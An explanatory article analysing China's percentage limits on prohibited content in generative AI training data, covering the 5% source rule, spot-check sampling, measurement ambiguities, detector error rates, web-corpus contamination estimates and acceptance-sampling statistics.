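# What Percentage Limits on Prohibited Training Data Can and Cannot Guarantee

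## The rules that set percentage limits

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to a user's request. Developers build them by training a model, a very large mathematical function with adjustable values, on an enormous collection of examples called the training corpus. A training program adjusts the values step by step until the model predicts the examples well. The corpus may include web pages, books, program code, photographs and recordings. The model processes text in units called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Developers gather much of the corpus in bulk from the internet, so nobody reads all of it, and some of it is pornographic, defamatory, pirated or, in some countries, politically forbidden.

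A percentage limit is one way to regulate such material. Someone draws a random sample from the corpus, judges each item in it (a document, an image, a clip), and accepts the data if the share of bad items is below a fixed figure. China's national standards set such limits at 5%, 4% and 2%.

The Chinese rules treat the stages of training separately. GB/T 45652-2025, a security specification for training data, defines them (国家市场监督管理总局, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范*, 2025). The model first acquires general knowledge through pretraining on very large-scale data. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of data, chosen to make it useful in particular fields or to bring its answers into line with human values.

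The drafters also say in the introduction that they regulate data because pretraining and fine-tuning data "directly determine" the quality and safety of what a model generates. Users see a model's answers, not its training data, so a limit on that data protects them only to the extent that this strong causal claim is true.

### The 5% limit on sources

The central text is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The administration issued it with the Standardization Administration of China on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national committee for cybersecurity standards, proposed and administers it. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

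Under this standard, a provider (whoever offers the AI service) must test each source of data twice. A source is a domain name, a data provider, an open-source dataset "or the like". Before collecting from a source, the provider assesses a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy information" (prohibited content), the provider may not collect from that source. After collecting, the provider samples the data it now holds from the source, and if the share exceeds 5%, it may not train on any of that data. The provider can have people check the samples, or use keywords or a classification model, which sorts items into categories.

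A source's contamination rate is the share of its items that are prohibited, and the limit applies to the whole source. Under a 5% limit, a website at exactly 5% passes, but one at 6% is excluded entirely, including the 94% of its pages that aren't prohibited.

The clause does not set a sample size. An outside assessor also works largely from the provider's paperwork. Under the reference method, the assessor picks at least 10% of the provider's sampling records, looks up the contamination rate in each, and checks what the provider did about any source above the limit.

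### What counts as prohibited content

An appendix to GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first four groups, which contain 29 of the risks, define what counts as prohibited content under the 5% limit.

Eight of them are violations of "socialist core values". These are incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else that laws and regulations forbid. Nine more are forms of discrimination, based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, plus a catch-all for other kinds. Five are commercial, including infringement of intellectual property (such as copyright), disclosure of trade secrets and unfair competition. Seven are wrongs to individuals, such as endangering someone's physical or mental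 health, using a person's likeness without permission, defamation, and breaches of privacy or of rights over personal information.

The two remaining risks, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for services in sensitive fields such as medical information or psychological counselling. The drafters left both risks out of the definition of prohibited content.

Safety is a broad term here. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated several of these texts. In its note on the draft of the data specification, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET writes that the term covers people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and "censorship of content that criticizes Communist Party rule".

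### Filtering and the spot checks

Providers must filter all training data, of every type, before using them, even data from a source that passes, and remove the prohibited content they find. The rules set no percentage for this duty, but percentages apply again when an assessor checks whether the filtering worked.

A second appendix to GB/T 45654 gives a reference method with two spot checks, and the provider has to pass both. In the manual check, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data (text, images, audio, video), and at least 96% must show none of the listed risks. The standard calls this share the qualified rate. In the technical check, keyword tools and classification models examine at least 10% of the data of each type, and the qualified rate must be at least 98%. A provider can therefore pass even if people find problems in up to 4% of the items they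 check, which is 160 in a sample of 4,000, and the tools flag up to 2% of theirs.

The appendix also requires a keyword library to contain at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. The library must have at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist core values and at least 100 for each of the nine under discrimination. It need not contain any for pirated text or breaches of privacy. Classification models must cover all 31 risks.

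GB/T 45652, the data specification, came into force on the same day and covers only the corpus. It sets the same 5% limit, at collection and again at preprocessing (the stage at which a provider cleans and filters what it has gathered). Providers have the same duty to filter everything, and must also record the results. The same 96% and 98% requirements apply, but the assessor draws the 4,000 items, and the 10%, from all the training data together. A provider with text, image, audio and video data would therefore have people check at least 4,000 items under this standard and 16,000 under the other.

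One of its checks is much stricter than these percentages. The assessor examines at least 1,000 items that the provider has already preprocessed. The provider passes if none contain prohibited content, or if it had logged every item that does and kept it out of training. Read literally, this means a provider fails if its filter missed a single bad item, although the same provider could have 160 bad items in the later sample of 4,000 and pass. The text does not explain how an assessor should reconcile the two results.

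Another percentage applies to the sources of data rather than to harmful content. For each type of data, such as images, code or text in one language, a provider must use several sources, and each must supply at least 1% of the total. Read literally, this allows at most 100 sources per type, which is hard to reconcile with a web crawl if every domain name counts as a source, as it can under GB/T 45654. However, the assessment clause refers to "each kind" of source, and the examples given are broad: websites, other organisations or individuals, and users of the service. On that reading, the 1% rule is a modest diversity requirement.

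### Where the rules allow no bad items

Fine-tuning data must meet all the requirements for pretraining data and some of their own. After filtering, the set must contain no known risky content, and the assessor tests this on at least 10% of the filtered data or 1,000 items. The word "known" limits the requirement, since a provider can only remove what its tools or staff have recognised. Still, the tolerance is zero, compared with 4% for pretraining data.

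GB/T 45654 is just as strict about annotated data. Annotation means adding labels, categories or other information to examples, by hand or automatically, often so that a model can learn what a good answer looks like. The standard distinguishes two kinds:

- Functional annotation teaches a model to carry out tasks. People must sample every batch. If they find inaccurate content, the provider has to annotate the batch again. If they find prohibited content, the whole batch is void, and one item suffices.
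- Safety annotation teaches a model to give safer answers. Here there is no sampling, because at least one reviewer must approve every single item.

A third standard, GB/T 45674-2025 (国家市场监督管理总局, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范*, 2025), covers annotation in more detail. It has the same issue and effective dates as the other two.

Both main texts mention deliberate sabotage, but neither sets a numerical limit for it. GB/T 45652 recommends that providers look for poisoned examples, which an attacker plants in the corpus to change how a model behaves, and repair or remove them. This item is optional for the assessor. GB/T 45654 requires providers to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger.

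### The separate test of outputs

The standards also cover the model's output. GB/T 45654 requires providers to ensure that at least 90% of what the model generates is free of all 31 risks. To test this, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk under socialist core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank and has the answers judged once by people and once by machine. At least 90% must pass each time.

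The assessor also draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions that the model should decline, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The assessor then draws another 300 from a bank of questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. This second bank has to include questions on China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, as well as on gender, age, occupation and health, so a model that declined every sensitive topic would fail.

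The rules permit a higher share of bad answers (10%) than of bad training items. The two figures measure different things, because providers build the question bank around the listed risks, while the training items are drawn at random from a corpus that is presumably mostly harmless.

### How the numbers came about

All the main figures first appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), which the committee put on its website on 11 October 2023. Under that draft, a source with more than 5% prohibited content went on a blacklist, and providers could not train on anything from that source.

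TC260 published the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), on 29 February 2024. The committee dropped the blacklist and split the 5% rule into a test before collection and a test after it, but kept the figures the same. It also kept them when it turned the document into a national standard, which it circulated in draft in May 2024.

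| | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | GB/T 45654, in force November 2025 | GB/T 45652, in force November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit per source | 5%, then blacklist | 5%, before and after collection | 5%, before and after collection, by random sample | 5%, at collection and at preprocessing |
| Manual spot check | 4,000 items from the whole corpus, 96% | Same | 4,000 items per data type, 96% | 4,000 items from the whole corpus, 96% |
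| Technical spot check | 10% of the corpus, 98% | Same | 10% per data type, 98% | 10% of the corpus, 98% |
| Output test | 1,000 questions, 90% | Same | Same | None |

The standing of the figures within the text did change. In TC260-003 the 96% and the 98% were requirements in the main body, and the list of risks was a normative (binding) appendix. In GB/T 45654 only the 5% limit and the 90% for outputs remain in the main body, while the spot checks and the list of risks have moved to appendices marked "for reference". One could reasonably argue that a provider with a qualified rate of 95% had broken no requirement of GB/T 45654. The argument is weaker under GB/T 45652, whose main body includes the 96% and the 98% in its evaluation methods.

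TC260 attached no reasoning to the numbers in any of these versions. Why 5% and not 3% or 10% remains unexplained.

### Recommended standards and the filing of services

In GB/T, GB stands for *guobiao* ("national standard") and T for *tuijian* ("recommended"). A recommended standard is not binding by itself. Mandatory standards have plain GB numbers, and China has one for generative AI, GB 45438-2025, which covers labels for AI-generated content. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists it among the existing mandatory standards.

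In practice, the filing system makes the difference smaller. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, but they left the procedure and criteria vague. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a commentary from the day TC260-003 came out, describes how the committee's document filled the gap. The document had no legal force and was not a national standard, but it was the only official text that gave any detail on what the assessment should contain. The commentary places it among the provisional rules that regulators favour and companies widely follow.

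Under TC260-003, a provider applying to file a service was to assess itself against every clause, or hire a third party to do so, and submit the report. Three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign an in-house assessment. Failing a clause did not automatically lead to rejection. The provider could show that another measure achieved the same effect, or explain how it would meet the requirement later, and the overall result became "partially met". GB/T 45654 keeps the link to filing but describes it more generally, stating in its introduction that the standard "supports" filing and registration as well as testing and evaluation.

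By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services through this process, 133 of them in the preceding two months. These figures come from 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Another 955 applications that run on a model someone else filed had completed a simpler registration with local offices.

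It is less clear how closely providers keep to the limits. In the introduction to its translation of GB/T 45654, CSET doubts that the more stringent measures are enforceable, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies. During 2026 the police inspected models and services that had already been filed or registered. The cyber bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published its conclusions in December, and they appear in 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau wrote that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove safety. It found that most operators had concentrated on getting their models to "say fewer wrong things" and had no verifiable control over outputs or over how data was moved and handled. It said the most common illusion of compliance was safety rules that companies announce but never carry out. This criticism is relevant to the 5% limit because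 an assessor checks that limit mainly through the provider's own records.

### Developments in 2026

Neither of the two main standards appears to have been revised by early December 2026. The new rules of that year do not change the percentages.

The most relevant new rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which cover AI companions and similar products. Five government bodies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 11 requires providers to obtain training data lawfully, clean and label it, make it more diverse, assess the safety of synthetic data and inspect the corpus routinely. The summary mentions no percentage. The older rules still apply, so a companion service that needs to file is also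 subject to the general standards.

Chinese legislators tend to leave numbers out of high-level texts. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, now includes an article on AI. Under that article, quoted in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026), the state supports the building of training data resources and will strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. When the companion rules were still a draft, SESEC expected national standards to follow, partly because quantified thresholds are difficult to define in such a general document.

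Further standards are being developed. At a meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, TC260's working group on AI safety discussed a mandatory standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It also voted on sending out for comment six guidance documents on AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government (每日新闻摘录, 2026, *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见*). On 26 November the National Data Administration published a draft policy on data for AI. Its twelve measures cover matters such as the lawful use of data in training, payment for data and liability when data change hands (高, 2026, *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*).

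## What exactly is being counted

The claim that 5% of a dataset is prohibited content is incomplete unless it specifies how large one item is, which data the percentage refers to, how often the model trains on each item, and what makes an item prohibited. Different answers can put the same data above or below a 5% limit. The tools that detect prohibited items also make mistakes, so the share they flag can differ from the true share.

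### Documents or tokens

Suppose a source contains 100 documents and five of them are bad. Its contamination rate by document is 5%, so it passes. If the five bad documents have 10,000 tokens each and the other 95 have 1,000 each, the bad documents hold 50,000 of the 145,000 tokens, and the rate by token is about 34%. If the bad documents are instead short posts of 100 tokens each, the rate by token is about 0.5%.

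Counting tokens reflects training better than counting documents does, because the model learns by predicting tokens and a long document supplies more of them. People checking the data, however, judge it by the document. GB/T 45654 applies its 5% limit to "the proportion of data content" and its spot checks to "data items", but defines neither term.

When a long document contains one bad passage, the measured rate depends on the unit counted. Suppose one in ten threads on a forum contains a threat, and each thread has 200 posts. If only one post in each of those threads is a threat, the rate is 10% by thread but 0.05% by post. If the limit falls between those rates, a provider that can choose the unit can pass without removing anything.

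Automated checkers require the same choice. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, on whole web pages. They split each page into 500-character pieces and gave the page the score of its most toxic piece, so one toxic passage was enough to get a long page flagged.

The gap between the percentage of documents and the percentage of tokens can be small in practice. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. It rated 4.7% of the distinct documents as harmful, and harmful documents made up 5.5% of the tokens in the training set. The two figures have different bases, since the token count includes repeated documents and covers only part of the data, but they fall on opposite sides of 5%.

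### One source, one type of data or everything

A low corpus-wide rate can hide a source made up entirely of prohibited content. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, while Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies about 97%. If every Wikipedia article were prohibited content, the rate for the whole corpus would rise by less than 0.07 percentage points. A limit applied to each source separately would exclude Wikipedia in that case.

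Common Crawl poses the opposite problem, because GB/T 45654 allows a source to be either a domain name or an open-source dataset, and a web archive is a dataset made of many domains. Suppose a crawl has a million pages, of which 40,000 come from pornographic sites and the rest are harmless. If the whole crawl counts as one source, its contamination rate is 4%, which is below the limit, so the provider may collect all of it and must rely on filtering to remove the pornography. If each domain counts as a source, every pornographic site has a rate of 100% and the provider may not collect from it.

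The result of a spot check can also depend on whether different types of data are sampled together or separately. Suppose a corpus is 90% text and 10% images by number of items, and 1% of the text and 20% of the images are bad. Under GB/T 45652, the assessor samples the whole corpus, so the overall rate of 2.9% bad items meets the 96% mark. Under GB/T 45654, each type is sampled separately, so the images fail by a wide margin.

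### Stored data and training data

Developers repeat sources they consider good and use others once or not at all. Dolma 3 deliberately includes such repeats, and Minder and colleagues kept them, so documents appear between two and seven times. Accidental repeats are common too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), citing Elazar and colleagues (2024), reports that more than half of the documents in several large training mixes have at least one duplicate.

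The contamination rate in training is the prohibited share of all the tokens the model is trained on, with each token counted every time the developer uses it. Suppose a tenth of a corpus's tokens come from a source with a contamination rate of 5%, and the rest have a rate of 1%. The stored corpus has a rate of 1.4%. If the developer trains on the dirtier source seven times and the rest once, the rate in training is 2.75%, almost double.

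Exposure can also be lower than the stored share, or even zero. Minder and colleagues trained one comparison model with the harmful documents left in the data but the training signal switched off for every token in them. An inspector sampling the files would have found harmful text in 5.5% of the tokens, although the model never learned to predict any of it. Neither spot check in the Chinese standards adjusts for differences between exposure and stored share, unless the assessor happens to sample the data in the same quantities as the model receives.

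### What goes under the label

The Chinese standards put incitement to overthrow the state, a pirated novel and a leaked home address under one label, and count each as one bad item. Some of these categories could use up the whole allowance on their own. For example, most of the recent text on the web is under copyright, so an assessor who regards unlicensed copying as infringement would fail almost any crawled source, even if its contents were inoffensive. An assessor who regards training as a lawful use would find almost no copyright violations.

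The measured share of documents containing personal information can depend heavily on whether they are counted before or after that information is replaced. The developers of FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus, replaced personal data with placeholders. In a sample of its Slovak part, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports placeholders in 3.74% of documents and a surviving email address in 0.009%. If each replaced or surviving detail counted as a privacy breach, the raw pages would have reached three quarters of a 5% limit before any pornography or incitement was counted. After the replacement, the same pages would count for almost none of the limit.

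The percentage also depends on how severe text must be to be counted. Minder and colleagues used the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which rates text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). A score of 1 can mean mild swearing, a 3 covers stereotypes about social groups and brief mentions of weapons or self-harm, and a 5 covers hate speech and violent threats. Minder and colleagues counted everything rated 3 or higher, which gives the 4.7%. With the same corpus and classifier, counting from 4 upwards gives 2.0%, and counting from 2 upwards gives 12.9%.

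What counts as prohibited political content depends on who writes the definition. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched 200,000 documents from Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3, for extremist text. They gave four language models three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from researchers. The models flagged between 195 and 1,356 documents, depending on the model and the definition. With the British definition alone, the range was 195 to 587. That definition includes promoting ideologies that aim to "undermine, overturn or replace the system of liberal democracy", while the Chinese list includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A pamphlet in favour of one-party rule could therefore be extremist under the British definition but unobjectionable under the Chinese list.

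People disagree even when they share a definition. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 of the texts that two models had both flagged and judged ten extremist. Another six were hate speech without extremist narratives, and four were news articles. In the study by Mendu and colleagues, two experts with more than five years' experience each labelled 491 web pages. Their labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

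In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences from a training set. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.46. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so reviewers would probably disagree less on ordinary web text. But even a 2% disagreement can change the verdict. If one reviewer finds that 3% of items are prohibited and another finds 5%, the corpus meets the 96% mark with the first reviewer and misses it with the second. The reference method in GB/T 45654 does not specify how many reviewers should judge each item.

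### Correcting for the checker's errors

Two numbers describe how a checker errs. Sensitivity is the share of bad items it flags, and specificity is the share of good items it leaves alone. Write *π* for the true contamination rate and *p* for the share of items flagged. Flags come from bad items that the checker catches and from good items that it flags by mistake:

*p* = sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*)

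Collecting the terms in *π* gives

*p* = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *π* + (1 − specificity)

and solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction (1978). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models used as judges.

These are the true rates that a flagged rate of exactly 2%, the most that the technical spot check allows, can stand for:

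| Sensitivity | Specificity 100% | Specificity 99.5% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 5.3% | 0% |

If the tools have perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 50%, they catch half of the bad items, so a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of 4%. This would reconcile the two spot checks, because a corpus that just meets the 96% mark when people check it would just meet the 98% mark when the tools do. But nothing shows that the drafters had this calculation in mind.

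With a specificity of 98%, false alarms alone can account for every flag, so the corpus could contain no prohibited data. At any lower specificity, even a clean corpus exceeds the limit.

The 98% mark can therefore penalize a provider for using better detection tools. If 4% of its corpus is prohibited material, the provider passes when its tools find half of the bad items and fails when they find more. It can also pass by making its tools less likely to flag anything, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections. The assessment method for the spot checks sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

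The correction has limits. If the flagged rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which is usually set to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes. When sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in either figure cause large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses this problem. No formula helps when an insensitive checker flags nothing, because a flagged rate near zero then provides almost no information about the true rate, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out.

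False alarms distort a count most when the content being counted is rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, shows this for a true rate of about one in a thousand. At that rate, 100,000 items include 100 bad ones, and a checker with 99% specificity raises 999 false alarms.

The formula also assumes that error rates are the same everywhere, but for word lists they aren't. Stranisci and colleagues tested a list of sexual vocabulary used to filter C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. The students who read a set of filter-flagged sentences would have kept 88.5% of them. Such a tool could measure a health forum for transgender people as heavily contaminated when it isn't,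 and a correction based on average error rates wouldn't fix that.

### How well the tools detect harmful text

Mendu and colleagues give the most useful figures for whole web pages. They separate "toxic" pages, which promote or contain harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss it neutrally, such as news reports or advice on suicide prevention. On their 491 labelled pages, Perspective API had a recall (sensitivity) of 0.51 and a precision of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the pages it flagged were toxic. When the researchers gave the language model GPT-4 Omni detailed instructions for judging the pages, it reached a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.87.

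HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, had a recall of 0.29 and a precision of 0.63 on a different test set, which the judge itself had labelled. After further training on the judge's labels, its recall rose to 0.78. Much of the initial failure was therefore a mismatch of definitions, because a tool built to find hate speech will miss instructions for buying drugs.

The same mismatch affects commercial and privacy violations. Stranisci and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Of the sentences it labeled unsafe, 34.7% fell under intellectual property and 33.9% under privacy. None of the filters was built to detect either category. The keyword library in GB/T 45654 can have the same gap.

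A more basic problem is that keyword searches don't distinguish pages that assert a claim from pages that refute it. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search index for large training corpora and searched a set of educational web pages for the phrase "vaccines cause autism". The top results included both pages that assert the claim and pages that refute it.

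Language models handle context better but can overestimate harm. Maini and colleagues found that small Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to text that human reviewers had scored 0. One model gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The article had jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball that sends out radiation.

### How much harmful content web corpora contain

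Mendu and colleagues applied their judge to a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered versions of it, C4 and FineWeb. They looked for hate and violence, sexual content, illegal activities, self-harm, and ideological harm such as misinformation.

| Corpus | Content counted | Share of documents | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | Toxic / topical | 4.1% / 3.4% | Mendu and colleagues |
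| C4 | Toxic / topical | 2.1% / 6.8% | Mendu and colleagues |
| FineWeb | Toxic / topical | 3.9% / 10.6% | Mendu and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 | Safety score of 3 or more | 4.7% | Minder and colleagues |
| Dolma | Extremist, confirmed by a second model | 0.08% to 0.14% | Nikolaev and Mattheis |

The toxic rates for Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb are all below 5%, so all three meet a 5% limit. If a checker can't tell discussion from promotion and flags topical pages too, the rates rise to 7.5% for Common Crawl, 8.9% for C4 and 14.5% for FineWeb, and all three fail. The ranking of the corpora also changes, because the filtered ones keep more news, health and legal pages.

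*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni, 2021) found explicit and abusive material in Common Crawl even after filtering. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite it for the estimate that 2% to 6% of pages contain hate speech and about 2% are sexually explicit. Mendu and colleagues measured a similar share of sexual content, 2.2%, but only 0.2% for toxic hate and violence. Researchers seem to agree much more on what counts as pornography than on what counts as hate speech.

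None of these rates is corrected for the checker's errors. The judge's recall is 0.79, so if it raised no false alarms, the true toxic rate in Common Crawl would be 5.2%, just over the limit. Its specificity on ordinary pages is unknown, since the test pages over-represent harm. But the same judge flagged only 2.1% of C4, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 2.1% of the good pages there. If its error rates are the same on both corpora, the true rate for Common Crawl is between about 2.6% and 5.2%.

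The figure for Dolma 3 is probably much too high as a measure of harm. Minder and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-read samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents with a score of 5, it confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. The documents flagged by mistake were typically domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. Opus also lowered the score of 85% of the documents rated 3, which takes them out of the harmful group. If the re-reading is right, fewer than 2% of all documents are both flagged and harmful. The researchers deliberately set a low threshold so that the classifier would miss few harmful documents, but they did not measure how many it missed.

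Nikolaev and Mattheis stress that the extremist share is also a lower bound, for the same reason. Even so, they conclude that Dolma probably includes hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content and hate speech.

A figure of 5% in a developer's documentation may be a share chosen in advance rather than a measurement. *Apertus* (2025), for example, describes language models trained after removing the 5% of documents in each language with the highest predicted toxicity. That share would have been the same for a very clean corpus or a very dirty one.

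None of these studies uses the 29 Chinese risks, and the three-corpus comparison covers only English, but they suggest which sources a 5% limit would exclude. If prohibited content means roughly what Mendu and colleagues call toxic, a general web crawl treated as a single source is near or below the limit and will usually pass. If each domain is treated as a separate source, the limit would exclude sites devoted to pornography or drug sales but leave in the harmful pages scattered across ordinary sites. If prohibited content also covers copyright, privacy or the mere discussion of forbidden subjects, many ordinary sources would fail.

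## What a passed sample proves about the corpus

Factory inspectors also deal with quantities too large to examine in full, so they examine a random sample and accept or reject the whole lot based on the result. This method is called acceptance sampling. Dodge and Romig (1929) worked out a version of it for the Bell telephone system in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*. The US military used acceptance sampling on bullets during the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship (*What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology).

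In the simplest version, the inspector examines a fixed number of items and counts the bad ones. The lot passes if the count is no higher than the acceptance number, the largest number of bad items allowed in the sample.

The manual spot check in GB/T 45654 works the same way. For exactly 4,000 items and a 96% pass mark, the acceptance number is 160. The calculations below assume that every item is labelled correctly, so the checker errors described earlier would add to the uncertainty. Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941).

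### The chance of passing

Let *π* be the true contamination rate and *n* the number of items drawn at random. Each draw turns up a bad item with probability *π*. The chance of finding exactly *d* bad items then follows the binomial distribution, which NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives as

P(*d*) = [*n*! / (*d*! (*n* − *d*)!)] × πᵈ × (1 − π)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

The part in square brackets counts the ways to place *d* bad items among *n* draws, and the rest is the probability of any one such placement. Adding up P(0), P(1) and so on to P(160) gives the chance that the corpus passes. Engineers plot this chance against the true rate and call the result the operating characteristic curve. For the manual spot check it has these values:

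| True contamination rate | Bad items expected in 4,000 | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 120 | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 4% | 160 | 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |
| 6% | 240 | under 1 in 10 million |

The chance of passing falls from near certainty to almost zero as the prohibited share rises from 3% to 5%. This is a strong guarantee. If the sample is random and the labels are right, a corpus with 5% prohibited content fails about 998 times in 1,000, and a corpus with 6% will practically never pass by luck.

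Smaller samples are much worse at distinguishing lots with different defect rates. In NIST's worked example, a lot passes if a sample of 52 items contains no more than 3 defective ones. Under that plan, a lot with 5% defective items passes 74% of the time, and a lot with 10% passes 22% of the time.

A confidence interval expresses the same precision as a range around the measured rate. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the rate in a sample of *n* items and the true rate π, is √(π(1 − π)/*n*). At 4% and 4,000 items, it is 0.31 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, so a provider that finds 160 bad items, a rate of 4%, has an interval from about 3.4% to 4.6%. If many people drew such samples and computed intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width would take four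 times as many items, or 16,000.

A provider that finds only 100 bad items in its sample has shown much more than the rule requires. Its measured rate is 2.5%, with an interval from about 2.0% to 3.0%. But if the provider reports only that it passed, a reader can't tell its corpus from one that passed with 160 bad items. NIST's handbook stresses that the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to estimate its quality. Requiring providers to publish the count would give outsiders an estimate too, without any extra sampling.

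### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

A sample can lead to two kinds of mistake, each of which hurts a different party. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines the producer's risk as the chance of rejecting a lot of acceptable quality, and the consumer's risk as the chance of accepting a lot too bad for the consumer to want. To calculate these risks, someone has to choose two defect rates, one at which a lot should nearly always pass and one at which it should nearly always fail.

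The Chinese standard specifies only the 96% mark. If a corpus with 3.5% prohibited data should pass, the producer's risk, or the chance that it fails, is 4%. If a corpus with 5% should fail, the consumer's risk, or the chance that it passes, is 0.2%. Dodge and Romig based their 1941 tables on a consumer's risk of 10%, which they had found most useful in practice. The spot check reaches that risk at a true rate of about 4.4%, so by their convention it protects the consumer against any higher rate.

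A provider whose corpus is exactly at 4% has roughly even odds of passing, so it needs to aim lower to pass reliably. The risk of failing also grows with the number of data types, because GB/T 45654 requires a separate sample for each. A provider with text, images, audio and video, each at 3.5%, has only about an 84% chance of passing all four manual checks.

The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad corpus passes, not the chance that a corpus that passed is bad. If 1,000 providers each submit a corpus with 4.5% prohibited data, about 67 pass, and all of them are over 4%. Dodge and Romig noted in 1929 that a consumer would prefer a promise about the share of delivered lots that are bad, but that this share also depends on how often producers submit bad lots, which the inspector doesn't know. They therefore promised only that any bad lot submitted would have a small chance of getting through.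 A passed spot check supports the same kind of claim, that a corpus much worse than 4% would very probably have failed.

### Why the size of the corpus hardly matters

A random sample of 4,000 documents estimates the share of bad documents about as precisely in a corpus of a billion, where it is only 0.0004% of the total, as in a corpus of a million. This is because the formula for the standard error uses the size of the sample, not the size of the corpus. If 4% of the documents are bad, each random draw has a 4% chance of finding a bad one in either corpus.

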